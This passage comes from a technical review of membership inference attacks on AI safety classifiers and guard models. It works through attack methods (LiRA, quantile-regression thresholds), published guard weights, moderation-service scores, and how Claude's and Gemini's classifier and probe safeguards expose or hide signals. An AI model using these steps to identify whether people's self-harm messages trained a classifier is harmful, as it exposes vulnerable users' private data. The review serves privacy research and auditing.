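Pre-training is already standard for guard models, but the image results suggest that it protects some tasks more than others. When added to the other measures, it reduced the leak to about a fifth of its previous size on CIFAR-10, but only to about three quarters on CIFAR-100. The pre-trained classifier correctly labeled 97% of new images on CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-100. The difference in protection may arise because pre-training helps most when general knowledge is enough to determine the label, which is often not the case for ambiguous messages.

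The number of training examples supports the same conclusion. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) derives a power law for fine-tuned classifiers and confirms it on images. The attacker's success falls by a constant factor each time the number of examples per class doubles. Jebreel and colleagues trained their models on about 2,500 images per class for CIFAR-10 and 250 for CIFAR-100. The distress classifier that Hughes and colleagues attacked was trained on 400 texts per class, so CIFAR-100 is the closer comparison.

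Hughes and colleagues also took several of the recommended precautions, including pre-trained models and early stopping. Their fully fine-tuned single-turn classifiers still leaked, with AUCs of up to roughly 0.71 after the correction for their choice of non-members. The attack on Jebreel and colleagues' pre-trained CIFAR-100 classifiers had an AUC of 0.68 and used 256 shadow models, while the attack on the safety classifiers used a single reference model.

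LoRA seems to offer more protection. *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) reports AUCs of at most 0.58 for text classifiers trained with LoRA. Hughes and colleagues' highest figure under LoRA without boundary selection is also about 0.58 after the same correction, but boundary examples leaked more.

Jebreel and colleagues suggest dividing the classifier's average loss on new examples by its average loss on training examples, a quick check that requires no attack. On CIFAR-10 this ratio was 71 under the original recipe, 1.9 under the improved one and 1.4 with pre-training. Across 41 sets of training choices, LiRA generally found more members when the ratio was higher, and classifiers with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. But the ratio is only a rough guide. The original shopping classifier, with a ratio of 1.7, leaked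 more than the improved CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1.9.

Fine-tuned text classifiers do not automatically meet this standard. For the DistilBERT sentiment classifier that Novak and Abusaqer trained, the ratio was between 4 and 5 on similar held-back sentences. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) tracked text classifiers in several languages and found that the gap between their confidence on training texts and on new texts widened as training continued. An attack on the French classifier was right only 50% of the time, while the English and Italian classifiers were among the most exposed. A low ratio, like the accuracy gap, can hide a few memorised messages.

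Weak results may also reflect weak attacks. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, attacked a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At a 1% false-positive rate, they identified 66.3% of members, compared with 17.5% for the best previous method. Their attack compares probabilities from before and after fine-tuning at the words the model predicts wrongly. It would not work directly on a safety classifier that returns a single verdict, because it needs a probability for every word. But it shows that fine-tuning can leave a much stronger trace than earlier attacks had detected.

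### When the attacker has no examples of the class

LiRA's attacker needs data like the target's training data, and for some kinds of content nobody outside law enforcement can lawfully collect it. An auditor checking whether a developer trained a model on child sexual abuse material cannot lawfully gather such images to train shadow models. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that England and Wales have legislated a defence for authorised organisations that test whether AI systems can produce this material, but that it is not yet in operation. The United States has no comparable exemption. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) notes that prompting for such images violates US law, so the auditor cannot lawfully ask the model to reproduce its training images there either.

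Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using harmless data in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*. They trained a target classifier on every class, withheld one or more classes from the attacker, and asked the attacker to identify which examples from those classes were in the training data. The attacker may query the target with a candidate from a withheld class but may not train on any examples from it. In a real audit, law enforcement might hold the few images to be tested.

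Shadow models fail in this setting because they were never trained on the missing label and give it a probability close to zero. Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 0.70 for a member and 0.30 for a non-member, while the shadow models give it 0.0001 in both cases. The difference between the natural logarithms of the target's and shadow models' probabilities is 8.9 for the member and 8.0 for the non-member. On a class the shadow models were trained on, a difference of 1 might be enough to suggest membership, so the attacker would flag both examples as members.

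Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. If the shadow models give almost the same tiny probability to every example of the class, subtracting their score leaves the attacker with the simple loss attack's ranking, plus some noise from the shadow models. Thaker and colleagues found that LiRA did about as well as a single threshold for all examples, and often worse. RMIA, which divides by the reference models' probability, often did worse than LiRA, even though the researchers let it use some examples of the missing class when scoring candidates.

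### Thresholds learned from harmless examples

Thaker and colleagues used the quantile regression attack that Bertran, Tang and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023). This attack gives each candidate its own threshold, as LiRA does, but without shadow models. The attacker trains one model to predict how confident the target would be about an example if the target had not trained on it.

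1. Collect examples that the target did not train on, from whatever classes are available.
2. Query the target with each one and record its confidence. Thaker and colleagues use the gap between the target's two highest outputs before it converts them to probabilities, so the attacker does not need to know the correct label.
3. Train a separate model to predict, from the example alone, the level of confidence that only 1% of comparable non-members would exceed.
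4. Query the target with the candidate, and guess "member" if its confidence is above the predicted level.

Step 3 relies on an uneven penalty called the pinball loss. If q is the predicted level and s is the target's actual confidence, the penalty is

0.99 × (s − q) when s is above q, and 0.01 × (q − s) when s is below q

The loss penalises a prediction that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is smallest when 99% of the scores fall below the prediction and 1% above it. Because this loss is hard to minimise in practice, Thaker and colleagues trained their model to predict a mean and a variance for each example, then used a normal distribution with those values to calculate the score that only 1% would exceed.

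For a classifier with two labels, the confidence score is LiRA's logit transform of the more probable label's probability. Suppose the attacker's model predicts a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the soup recipe request. The threshold at the 1% level is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, or 5.4. The target's probability of 0.99 gives a score of 4.6, so the attacker does not flag the request. For "lol I'm so done with everything", the predicted mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the threshold is 1.8. The target's probability of 0.90 gives a score of 2.2, so the attacker flags the message.

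This can work for a missing class because the attacker's model learns which features make an example easy or hard to classify, and many classes share some of those features. A cluttered photograph may be hard to classify whether it shows a lamp or a dog, and a vague message may be hard whatever its topic.

An attacker using quantile regression also needs to know less about the target. In Bai and colleagues' comparison of attacks, a LiRA or RMIA attacker must know the target's design and training settings, among other things, while quantile regression requires only data from a similar source. However, they found that attacks with shadow models were generally stronger and more stable when suitable data was available for every class. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) extends quantile regression to large language models, where training even one shadow model takes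 a lot of compute.

### Results on missing classes

The table gives results for the missing classes at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would find 1% of members.

| Data | Classes withheld from the attacker | Members found by quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, in 20 broad classes | 1 of 20 | 3.8% on average, against 1.4% for LiRA |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 1 of 10 | slightly more than LiRA |
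| ImageNet photographs | 100 to 900 of 1,000 | about 3.8% |
| Texas hospital records | 10 of 100 | up to twice as many as RMIA |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 2 of 20 | up to six times as many as RMIA |

On ImageNet, the attacker did better than a single threshold even with 990 of the 1,000 classes withheld. An attacker with all the data found 9.0% of members, so withholding most of the classes reduced the attack's success by more than half.

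On CIFAR-100, quantile regression found an average of 2.7 times as many members as shadow models did. This average is a much better guide than the 11-fold improvement that Thaker and colleagues emphasise, which comes from the most favourable of 20 classes. Each class had only 500 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to five false accusations. By AUC, quantile regression did best on the hospital records and the newsgroup posts, but RMIA beat it on the ten-class photographs and neither was clearly better on CIFAR-100.

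Finding 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate gives the same multiplier, 3.8, as finding 19% at 5%. Precision is therefore the same as in the first table of this section, at 79%, 30% or 4% depending on how common members are. An auditor who flags one image has only weak evidence that it was a member, far short of legal proof.

Testing a whole collection would be more informative. Out of 1,000 known images, an auditor would expect about 10 flags if the developer had used none of them and 38 if the developer had used them all, which is a clear difference. If the developer had used 100, the auditor would expect about 13 flags, which is hard to distinguish from 10.

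These calculations assume that the false-positive rate is 1% on the missing class. Thaker and colleagues could measure that rate because they had non-members from the class, which is the same kind of advantage that Jebreel and colleagues took away from their attacker. A real auditor would have no such non-members. If the target model were unusually confident about the whole class, the auditor might flag 4% of it even if the developer had trained on none of it.

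Thaker and colleagues prove that the false-positive rate carries over under one condition. Let h(x) be the list of features that the attacker's model computes from an example x, and let q(x) be its threshold, a weighted sum of those features. If the model has minimised the pinball loss, then for every list of weights v,

average over familiar non-members of (v · h(x)) × (1[s > q(x)] − α) = 0

where α is the desired false-positive rate and 1[s > q(x)] is 1 if the target's score exceeds the threshold and 0 if not. Now suppose that we can turn the familiar examples into the new population by counting each one v · h(x) times, for some v. The left-hand side is then the new population's false-positive rate minus α, so that rate must equal α.

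The condition is demanding, because no reweighting of familiar examples can produce an example unlike any of them. Thaker and colleagues applied the theorem to the full range of data, including the missing class, so the overall false-positive rate can be low even when the rate on that class is much higher. If the missing class makes up 5% of the data, a false-positive rate of 20% on that class would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. The researchers checked the condition approximately, using two summary dimensions of the features. The condition fitted worst on CINIC-10, where the attack was weakest, and best on ImageNet. Three datasets are too few to establish that the condition explains the differences in the attack's performance.

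The only result for text is on newsgroup posts, and its set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for 30 passes over the data, ten times as many as Hughes and colleagues used, which would normally cause heavy overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a stronger weight penalty reduced the share of members found from 4.6% to 1.3%, but the target's accuracy also fell from 76% to 55%. The researchers report that differential privacy also stopped the attack, but their private classifiers were right about 10% of the time with ten classes and 5% with twenty, which is no better than guessing. That test provides little evidence about the defence, because a classifier that has learned nothing can't leak its training data.

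### An outsider without unsafe examples

An outsider with no unsafe examples could not use shadow models to attack a safe/unsafe classifier, because a shadow classifier trained only on safe messages would learn to answer "safe" every time. The outsider could still use quantile regression if the classifier returns scores. They could write or collect several thousand harmless messages after the classifier's release, which guarantees that the messages are non-members, and learn thresholds from the classifier's scores on them.

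How well this would work is uncertain, because Thaker and colleagues never tested a classifier with only two labels. The fewest classes they tested was ten, in CINIC-10, where quantile regression barely improved on shadow models even though the attacker had examples of nine of the ten classes. With two labels, the attacker would learn how confident the classifier is when it labels a message "safe" and would have to assume that its confidence behaves the same way when it labels one "unsafe". A classifier trained on few messages expressing distress may well be less confident about all of them, and the thresholds would then be too high to identify most members.

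More often, an outsider lacks examples of only one kind of unsafe content. Someone with examples of threats and hate speech but none of self-harm can still train a shadow classifier with the label "unsafe". That classifier will probably underestimate how unsafe many self-harm messages are, which makes non-members look like members, but it will not give "unsafe" a probability near zero. Thaker and colleagues withheld whole labels, so their results do not measure this milder problem.

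Most attackers would not lack examples. Conversations about despair are legal to possess, and attackers can also use the public datasets on which Hughes and colleagues trained their distress and depression classifiers. The lack of examples mainly hampers people investigating classifiers of illegal images, and outsiders attacking a classifier trained on clinical records unlike any public data. For ordinary distress classifiers, the greater difficulty is that so few of the candidates are members.

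## Guard models with published weights

An outsider attacking a hosted classifier sees only what the operator returns. But several companies publish the weights of their guard models, so anyone can download one, run it on any text as often as they like and read every number it computes. How much this helps an attacker depends on the guard's training texts and on what the developer trained it to predict.

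### How developers train them

Llama Guard dates from 2023 and ShieldGemma from 2024. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger family from Alibaba's Qwen team, and *PGuard* still used Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 as comparison models in November 2026. Two newer guards came out in the summer of 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a pair of models from Astroware AI, and *Shieldstral* (2026) presents one from Mistral, announced on August 4 in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026).

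| Guard | Billions of weights | Verdict | Loss covers | Training examples | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 | "safe" or "unsafe", then category codes | not stated | about 10,500 | Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, replies from a Llama model, labels from Meta's red team |
| ShieldGemma | 2, 9 and 27 | "Yes" or "No" | not stated | 10,500 | Mostly synthetic, some Anthropic data, labels from three raters |
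| Qwen3Guard (generative) | 0.6, 4 and 8 | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", then a category | not stated | 1.19 million | Human-annotated and synthetic |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 and 4 | a label naming the rule involved | label only | 1.23 million | Synthetic, in 46 languages |
| Shieldstral | 3 | "yes" or "no" | answer only | 54.1 million | Mostly open-source datasets, some synthetic text and images |

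The "loss covers" column shows whether the developer trained the model to predict every token of an example, including the user's message, or only the verdict at the end. Astroware and Mistral trained their guards to predict only the verdict. For the three guards marked "not stated", the training sections describe ordinary fine-tuning without saying which tokens the loss covers. Developers often, but not always, leave the prompt out of the loss in such training. Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version, in which small added layers output the label probabilities directly. The loss for that version covers only the labels, which the layers predict once at the end of the user's message and then at every token of the reply.

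None of the five reports describes training on conversations from the company's own customers. *ShieldGemma* lists privacy among the reasons for avoiding such data. Public datasets can still contain real people's chats, as WildChat does. Some developers disclose very little about their training data. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tabulates the training data of many guards, lists only "in-house data" for Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

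The developers also treated hard examples in opposite ways, which should affect how much their guards leak. Google started with about 134,000 texts, used an older Gemma model to estimate the probability that each one broke a rule, and kept mainly those with a probability near 0.5, spread over many topics. ShieldGemma therefore trained largely on texts whose labels were uncertain beforehand, for up to about six passes if each training step used 16 separate examples.

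The Qwen team split its data in half and relabeled each half with models trained on the other. It labeled a text "controversial" when a strict model and a lenient one disagreed. Mistral discarded examples when another language model disagreed with the recorded label. Both wanted cleaner labels, but the texts they changed or removed are similar to boundary examples. Cleaning should therefore remove some of the examples most exposed to membership inference, although the next-hardest ones may then become more exposed.

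Repeating training examples, by contrast, increases the leak. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, exact copies increased the leak from boundary examples, and reworded copies increased it less. Mistral paired each harmful text with several questions, such as whether it is unsafe and whether it promotes violence, and duplicated these pairs to balance the classes. This method lies between exact and reworded copying because it changed the wording of the question but kept the text the same.

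### What the weights add

Anyone who downloads a guard model can read its exact verdict probabilities, with no rounding, query limit or record of their queries. They can also see the separate probabilities used to calculate the score. For example, probabilities of 0.72 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No" give the same score as 0.09 and 0.01. Mistral's training loss raises the right answer's probability relative to every other token, so the two answers' total probability could be slightly informative about membership in a way the score is not. This total probably adds little information, because a trained guard puts nearly all its probability on the two answers.

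The attacker can also choose the instructions. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow its list of categories by sometimes deleting the violated category from the instructions and changing the label to "safe". The same message could therefore appear in training as "safe" or "unsafe", depending on the list that came with it. An attacker with the weights can test the message with many lists, while a hosted service may not let users change the list.

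Some guards' verdicts are harder to score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that reasons before it classifies, so the probability of its verdict depends on the reasoning it wrote first. An attacker could have the model generate its reasoning many times and average the resulting probabilities.

The weights also let the attacker measure how probable the guard finds the message itself. Adding up the logarithms of the guard's token probabilities gives

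log p(text) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …

Published weights let an attacker compute the probability a guard model assigns to a message, which a service that returns only a verdict does not reveal. Comparing this with the probability under the public base model shows whether fine-tuning made the message more predictable. Ilić and colleagues used this kind of comparison to attack a fine-tuned GPT-2, but their model had been trained to predict the text. If a guard's loss covered only the verdict, fine-tuning may hardly have changed the message's probability.

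The base model is a poor reference for the verdict because it has not learned the task. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.5 for every message, subtracting its score changes nothing, and the attacker is left with the plain loss attack. Inan and colleagues found that the original Llama 2 did not answer "safe" or "unsafe" when they tried it as a classifier. An attacker with the weights can do better with Watson and colleagues' shortcut, which trains the guard further and uses the result as the reference.

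An attacker with suitable data could also train reference models from the same base model. The smaller HaloGuard took eight hours to train on two high-end processors. Training 64 such models, the number at which LiRA's performance levelled off in Bai and colleagues' tests, would take about 1,000 processor-hours. A company or a well-funded research group could afford that, but HaloGuard's synthetic data would be harder to imitate than its training settings.

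A guard's sibling models make poor references if they trained on the same data, because subtracting a sibling's score removes most of the evidence of membership. Suppose a guard gives a member's label a probability of 0.90 and its larger sibling gives it 0.85 because both memorised it. The difference in log probability is only 0.06, whereas a reference that had never seen the message might give 0.40, for a difference of 0.81. The attacker should instead compare each sibling with an outside reference and combine the results. A guard trained on different data could serve as that reference, and also as a reference in an attack on a private classifier.

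### Modelling the text as well as the label

Whether the probability of the text reveals membership depends on the training objective. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, compared classifiers that learn only which label fits a text with classifiers that also learn to predict the text. The second kind gives every text and label a joint score:

log p(text, label) = log p(text) + log p(label | text)

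The classifier calculates the probability of each label by comparing the joint scores for the same text, so log p(text) cancels out. Suppose the joint scores for a message are −42.1 with "unsafe" and −44.3 with "safe". The difference of 2.2 gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.90. If training on the message raises both scores by 12, to −30.1 and −32.3, the probability is still 0.90. A customer who sees only label probabilities cannot detect the change, which is visible only in the joint scores.

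Makroo and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's advantage in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any one event. The advantage is at most the distance between the target's and a shadow model's distributions over texts, plus the average distance between their distributions over labels given the text. The first term adds nothing for a classifier that models only labels.

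A higher limit does not prove that joint models actually leak more. A second result is firmer, but it only compares attacks on the same model. Anyone with the full set of joint scores can calculate the label probabilities, but the label probabilities are not enough to recover the joint scores. The best attack on the joint scores is therefore at least as strong as the best attack on the label probabilities.

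The experiments covered nine public datasets, including news topics, film reviews and hate speech. Makroo and colleagues trained all the transformers, which had up to 12 layers, from scratch and attacked them in several ways. The table gives average AUCs for attacks that use label probabilities. The trained attack model learns to recognise members from those probabilities and the true label.

| Classifier | Loss attack | Trained attack model |
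|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label only | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Predicts words that a filter has masked | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Rebuilds text and label from noise (diffusion) | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Predicts the text after being given the label | 0.76 | 0.81 |

They also trained a language model to predict the text first and the label last. When they took its verdict from the final position, as guards do, the trained attack had an AUC of 0.55. When they computed a joint score for each possible label instead, the AUC rose to 0.95. The loss attack's AUC barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.57. This fits the theory, since the probability of the text cancels out of a loss based on label probabilities.

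The label-last model had memorised a good deal about its training texts, and the usual way of querying it hid this. Makroo and colleagues compared the scores of training and test texts on five datasets, and on all five the gap was wider for the label-last model than for the label-first one. They recommend the label-last design with a single verdict, and advise companies to return probabilities rather than raw scores. Both recommendations assume that the attacker cannot get the weights, and the study excludes attackers who can. Anyone with the weights can compute the joint scores.

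The 0.95 may be too high for a real attack. The attack model was reportedly trained on known members and non-members of the target's own training set, which an outsider would rarely have. A text's probability also depends on its length and style, so any difference between a dataset's training and test texts would look like memorisation. Novak and Abusaqer's sentiment study found such a difference in SST-2, one of the nine datasets.

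Today's guards give their verdict after the text, as the label-last model does, but what HaloGuard and Shieldstral learn from the safety data is closer to what a classifier that predicts only the label learns. They can still compute the probability of a message, but they learned to do so from the base model's earlier training on other texts. The same is true of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and the generative Qwen3Guard if their loss left out the prompt. If the loss included the prompt, their weights may reveal far more than their verdicts do. An outsider could look for signs that it did by checking whether prompts like those in the training data became much more predictable after fine-tuning.

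### Several models from one dataset

Developers often release a guard in several sizes. ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard each come in three, and Astroware trained both HaloGuard models on the same 1,227,290 examples. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a related case, in which a company trains separate models for different tasks on one dataset.

Their attacker knows that the models share a dataset, can see their output probabilities and has similar data. For each task, the attacker trains five shadow models, using the same five splits of the data for every task. The shadow models trained on the same split form a group, so a candidate has the same membership status for every model in the group. For each candidate, the attacker combines the group's outputs, including the loss and confidence on each task, into one list, then trains a classifier to tell members'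 lists from non-members'.

| Data | Tasks | Best single-model AUC | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | gender, open mouth, big nose | 0.649 | 0.732 |
| UTKFace faces | age, gender, race | 0.793 | 0.925 |
| FairFace faces | age, gender, race | 0.758 | 0.863 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | diagnosis, age, place on the body | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| Blog posts | gender, age, star sign | 0.832 | 0.888 |

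Combining the models also helped at low false-positive rates. On UTKFace, the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, which roughly doubles the odds that an example flagged as a member is one.

The blog posts are the only text data, and the models trained on them have a set-up similar to a guard model's. Huang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a separate copy of Qwen3, with 1.7 billion weights, for each task. The loss covered only the answer, but a single model still leaked heavily, so training on the answer alone is not enough to protect the texts. They made ten passes over at most 5,000 posts, which encourages memorisation. The star-sign model leaked most, with an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.663 for the gender model. A blog post usually contains little evidence of its writer's star sign, so the model probably had to memorise the answers, much as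 a safety classifier memorises a label that the message does not support.

An extra model cannot weaken the best possible attack, since the attacker can ignore it. How much it helps depends on whether the models leak in different ways. Huang and colleagues give a formula for the gain, which for two models that leak equally comes down to

gain = 2 / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their membership signals. The gain is 2 if the signals are independent, 1.33 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.05 if it is 0.9.

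They tested this by pairing a gender classifier with six other face classifiers. The big-nose classifier, which represented faces most differently from the gender classifier, raised the attack's AUC by 0.158, while the most similar classifier raised it by only 0.017. But the gender classifier alone leaked almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.521, while the big-nose classifier alone had an AUC of 0.649. Most of the 0.158 increase therefore comes from the big-nose classifier's own leakage rather than from combining the two.

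This study did not combine different sizes of a model trained for one task. Two sizes of a guard learn the same labels, so their signals may overlap heavily, and combining them may add little. However, earlier work found that copies of a model trained with different random seeds exposed largely different members, and two sizes of a guard differ in more than their seed. Only a direct test would show how much combining a family of guards adds.

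The results apply more directly to a company that trains separate classifiers for self-harm, eating disorders and abuse on the same conversations. Huang and colleagues compared separate models with a single network that shared most of its weights across tasks. On UTKFace, the combined attack reached 0.960 against the separate models and 0.799 against the shared one. The shared network was also 13 percentage points less accurate on race and 7 points less accurate on gender. Most guards already handle all their categories with one set of weights, which may limit this kind of leak.

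Guards from different companies can share training data too. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both drew on Anthropic's public data, so the same prompt may have helped train both. Because their labels came from different raters and policies, the two models' membership signals would be less alike, and an attacker would learn more by combining them.

### No published attack on a released guard

Nobody appears to have published a membership inference attack on a released guard model's training set. Hughes et al. attacked classifiers they had trained themselves, and neither Makroo et al. nor Huang et al. tested a guard model.

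Such a test requires known members and comparable non-members. *TRACE* lists some guards with named training sets, including WildGuard (86,759 examples) and Nvidia's NemotronGuard (514,617). A researcher with access to those datasets would know the members but would still need texts from the same source that the guard had not trained on. Developers already have such texts. Meta split its Llama Guard data at random and held back about 3,500 examples, Google reserved 4,500 for testing ShieldGemma, and Astroware kept about 32,000 out of HaloGuard's training set. Each company could run a fair test on its own guard if it removed near-copies that appeared on both sides of the split.

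Some training sets are so large that many of their examples would probably be hard to identify. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that attacks on pre-training data barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because the models were trained with few passes over very large datasets. Qwen3Guard and HaloGuard were trained on several hundred times as many examples as any classifier that Hughes and colleagues attacked on 2,000 prompts. Llama Guard's training set was much smaller, but Meta made only about one pass over it.

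ShieldGemma is a more promising target because it was trained in several passes on 10,500 examples, selected with a preference for texts whose classification was uncertain. However, a language model wrote most of those texts, so identifying one would reveal something about Google's training data but nothing about a person. The danger would be greater if a company published the weights of a distress classifier trained on its own users' conversations. Once people had downloaded the weights, the company could no longer limit queries or withdraw the model, and attackers could use any better method researchers found later.

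## Moderation services and classifiers behind a chatbot

A company that keeps its classifier's weights private also controls how much of the output others see. Moderation services return detailed results to any developer with an account, while companies that run a classifier behind their own chatbot usually reveal only whether it intervened. Hughes and colleagues assume that the attacker sees probabilities and that the provider trained the classifier on its users' private conversations. OpenAI's moderation service nearly meets both conditions. The classifiers that guard Claude and Gemini, which Hughes and colleagues cite as examples, do not fully meet either.

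### Scores and severity levels

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that checks text and images for 13 categories of harm. For each category, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence that the content belongs in that category. One category covers people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, and anyone with a developer account can get scores for it, subject to a rate limit.

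An outsider does not know enough about OpenAI's model to train close copies of it. They could instead use a published guard such as Llama Guard as the reference model, or learn a threshold for each message by quantile regression. Quantile regression requires non-members, which could be anything written since OpenAI released omni-moderation-2024-09-26 in September 2024.

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and warns developers that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. An upgrade would make an attacker's thresholds out of date, but the older version could serve as a good reference model. If a message's self-harm score rises from 0.40 to 0.90 after an upgrade, while the scores of similar messages hardly change, the new version may have been trained on that message. An attacker could make this comparison only with a score from the older version.

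Microsoft's equivalent, Azure AI Content Safety, returns severity levels, which measure how serious the content is rather than how sure the classifier is. Microsoft's *Harm categories* gives a scale from 0 to 7 for each of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Developers can also ask for a shorter scale, on which 0 and 1 become 0, 2 and 3 become 2, and so on. The shorter scale gives a 2 to two of Microsoft's self-harm examples: a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes (level 2 on the full scale) and a plea for advice from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide (level 3).

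Attackers who see only levels cannot use LiRA, which needs a probability. They would have to alter a message until its level changes, as in the label-only attacks. This is somewhat easier with the full eight-level scale than with a plain verdict, because the scale has seven boundaries instead of one, and a small change to the message may be enough to cross the nearest. But the attacker also has to guess which of the eight levels the message had in the training data. Microsoft lists only four levels (safe, low, medium and high) for the content filters on Foundry, its platform for hosting AI models.

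### Users' messages in the training data

OpenAI has been unusually open about using real messages. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built an earlier moderation model. The researchers took a large random sample of production traffic, the text customers were sending to OpenAI's models, masked personal details, and scored each text with the version of the moderation model they had at the time. They sent three groups of texts to annotators: a random selection, those with high scores, and those with scores closest to 0.5. The paper predates ChatGPT, so this traffic did not include ChatGPT conversations.

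This method, called active learning, finds rare kinds of content much faster than random sampling. In one experiment, each round scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000 of them. The table combines those numbers with the shares of each kind of text that Markov and colleagues report.

| | In the pool | Selected for training | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 500,000 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
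| Safe texts | about 483,000 | about 1,190 | 0.25% |
| Self-harm texts | about 450 | about 37 | 8% |

A self-harm text in the pool was about 20 times as likely as an average text to end up in the training set. This makes an attack more precise on self-harm texts, whose authors also have the most to lose. If a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8, as in the headline result for the distress classifier, the probability of membership rises from 0.4% to 1.5% for an average text and from 8% to about 25% for a self-harm text. A positive result on a self-harm text would still be wrong about three times out of four, and more often if the text might never have been in the pool.

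Texts that score near 0.5 resemble boundary examples. OpenAI's came from customers, while the similar texts that Google selected for ShieldGemma were mostly synthetic. Markov and colleagues tried to remove labelling errors by splitting the training set in two, training a model on each half and using it to check the labels in the other half. When an audit found that more than 30% of a sample of the disputed labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all of the disputed texts.

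Markov and colleagues also deleted words from training texts one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stayed above 0.8, which cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. Usually only an unsafe word or phrase remained. In a few cases the remaining text was long and close to the original, which they took as a hint that the model had memorised training samples. They did not run the same test on texts outside the training set, so we can't tell how much of this was memorisation.

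Markov and colleagues found that training a moderation model on real user messages greatly improved its detection of self-harm. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds rare cases with few false alarms. A model trained on 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 on self-harm in production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.621. The synthetic examples mainly targeted a bias in how the model judged hateful content, so this was not a fair test of synthetic data for self-harm. Even so, the result helps explain why a company would want its users' messages to train on.

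OpenAI still builds its moderation data in much the same way. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists sources including public and licensed data, information from users, and text that trainers and researchers wrote or generated. The company says it combines "de-identified real-world data" with active learning, expert annotation and synthetic text, but does not say which products the real-world data came from. De-identification mainly protects people from someone who reads the dataset. It protects them much less from a membership inference attack, because the attacker already has the message and can mask the names in it before querying the classifier.

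Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* says that the company does not store the texts customers submit for screening or train the service's models on them. Messages that pass through the service should therefore not become part of its built-in classifiers' training sets. It is less clear whose data did train those classifiers, because Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for the service names no source.

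Azure customers can also train custom categories on examples they supply. A clinic could use this feature to build a detector from its patients' messages, which would put those patients at risk. Microsoft's promise about texts submitted for screening would not protect them, since the clinic chose the training data. An outsider would normally have to reach the detector through the clinic's app and would see only what the app did with the result.

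### Classifiers that show only an intervention

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safeguards that Anthropic built to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier screens the user's input. Another estimates, after each token of Claude's reply, the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops, but the user never sees the estimate itself.

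The stopping point reveals slightly more than a verdict alone, because it shows where the estimate first passed the threshold. To use this, an attacker would have to get the candidate text into Claude's reply, perhaps by asking Claude to repeat it. Claude might refuse or change the wording, and the input classifier might block the request first.

Anthropic's later design makes an intervention harder to interpret. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with one that scores the reply together with the conversation before it. They also put a classifier that uses little compute in front of a more accurate one. In one version, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second, and the system refused only when the second also flagged it. An attacker who alters a message until the refusal disappears cannot tell which of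 the two scores dropped below its threshold.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As Claude processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w holds the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is the inverse of the logit transform φ. The probe takes very little computation to run because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. It is also hard to imitate, because an outsider would need Claude's activations to train reference probes, and Anthropic does not publish them.

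In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their results informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. If a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of just answering. In one set-up they tested, the probe decides only the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a Gemini model with written instructions.

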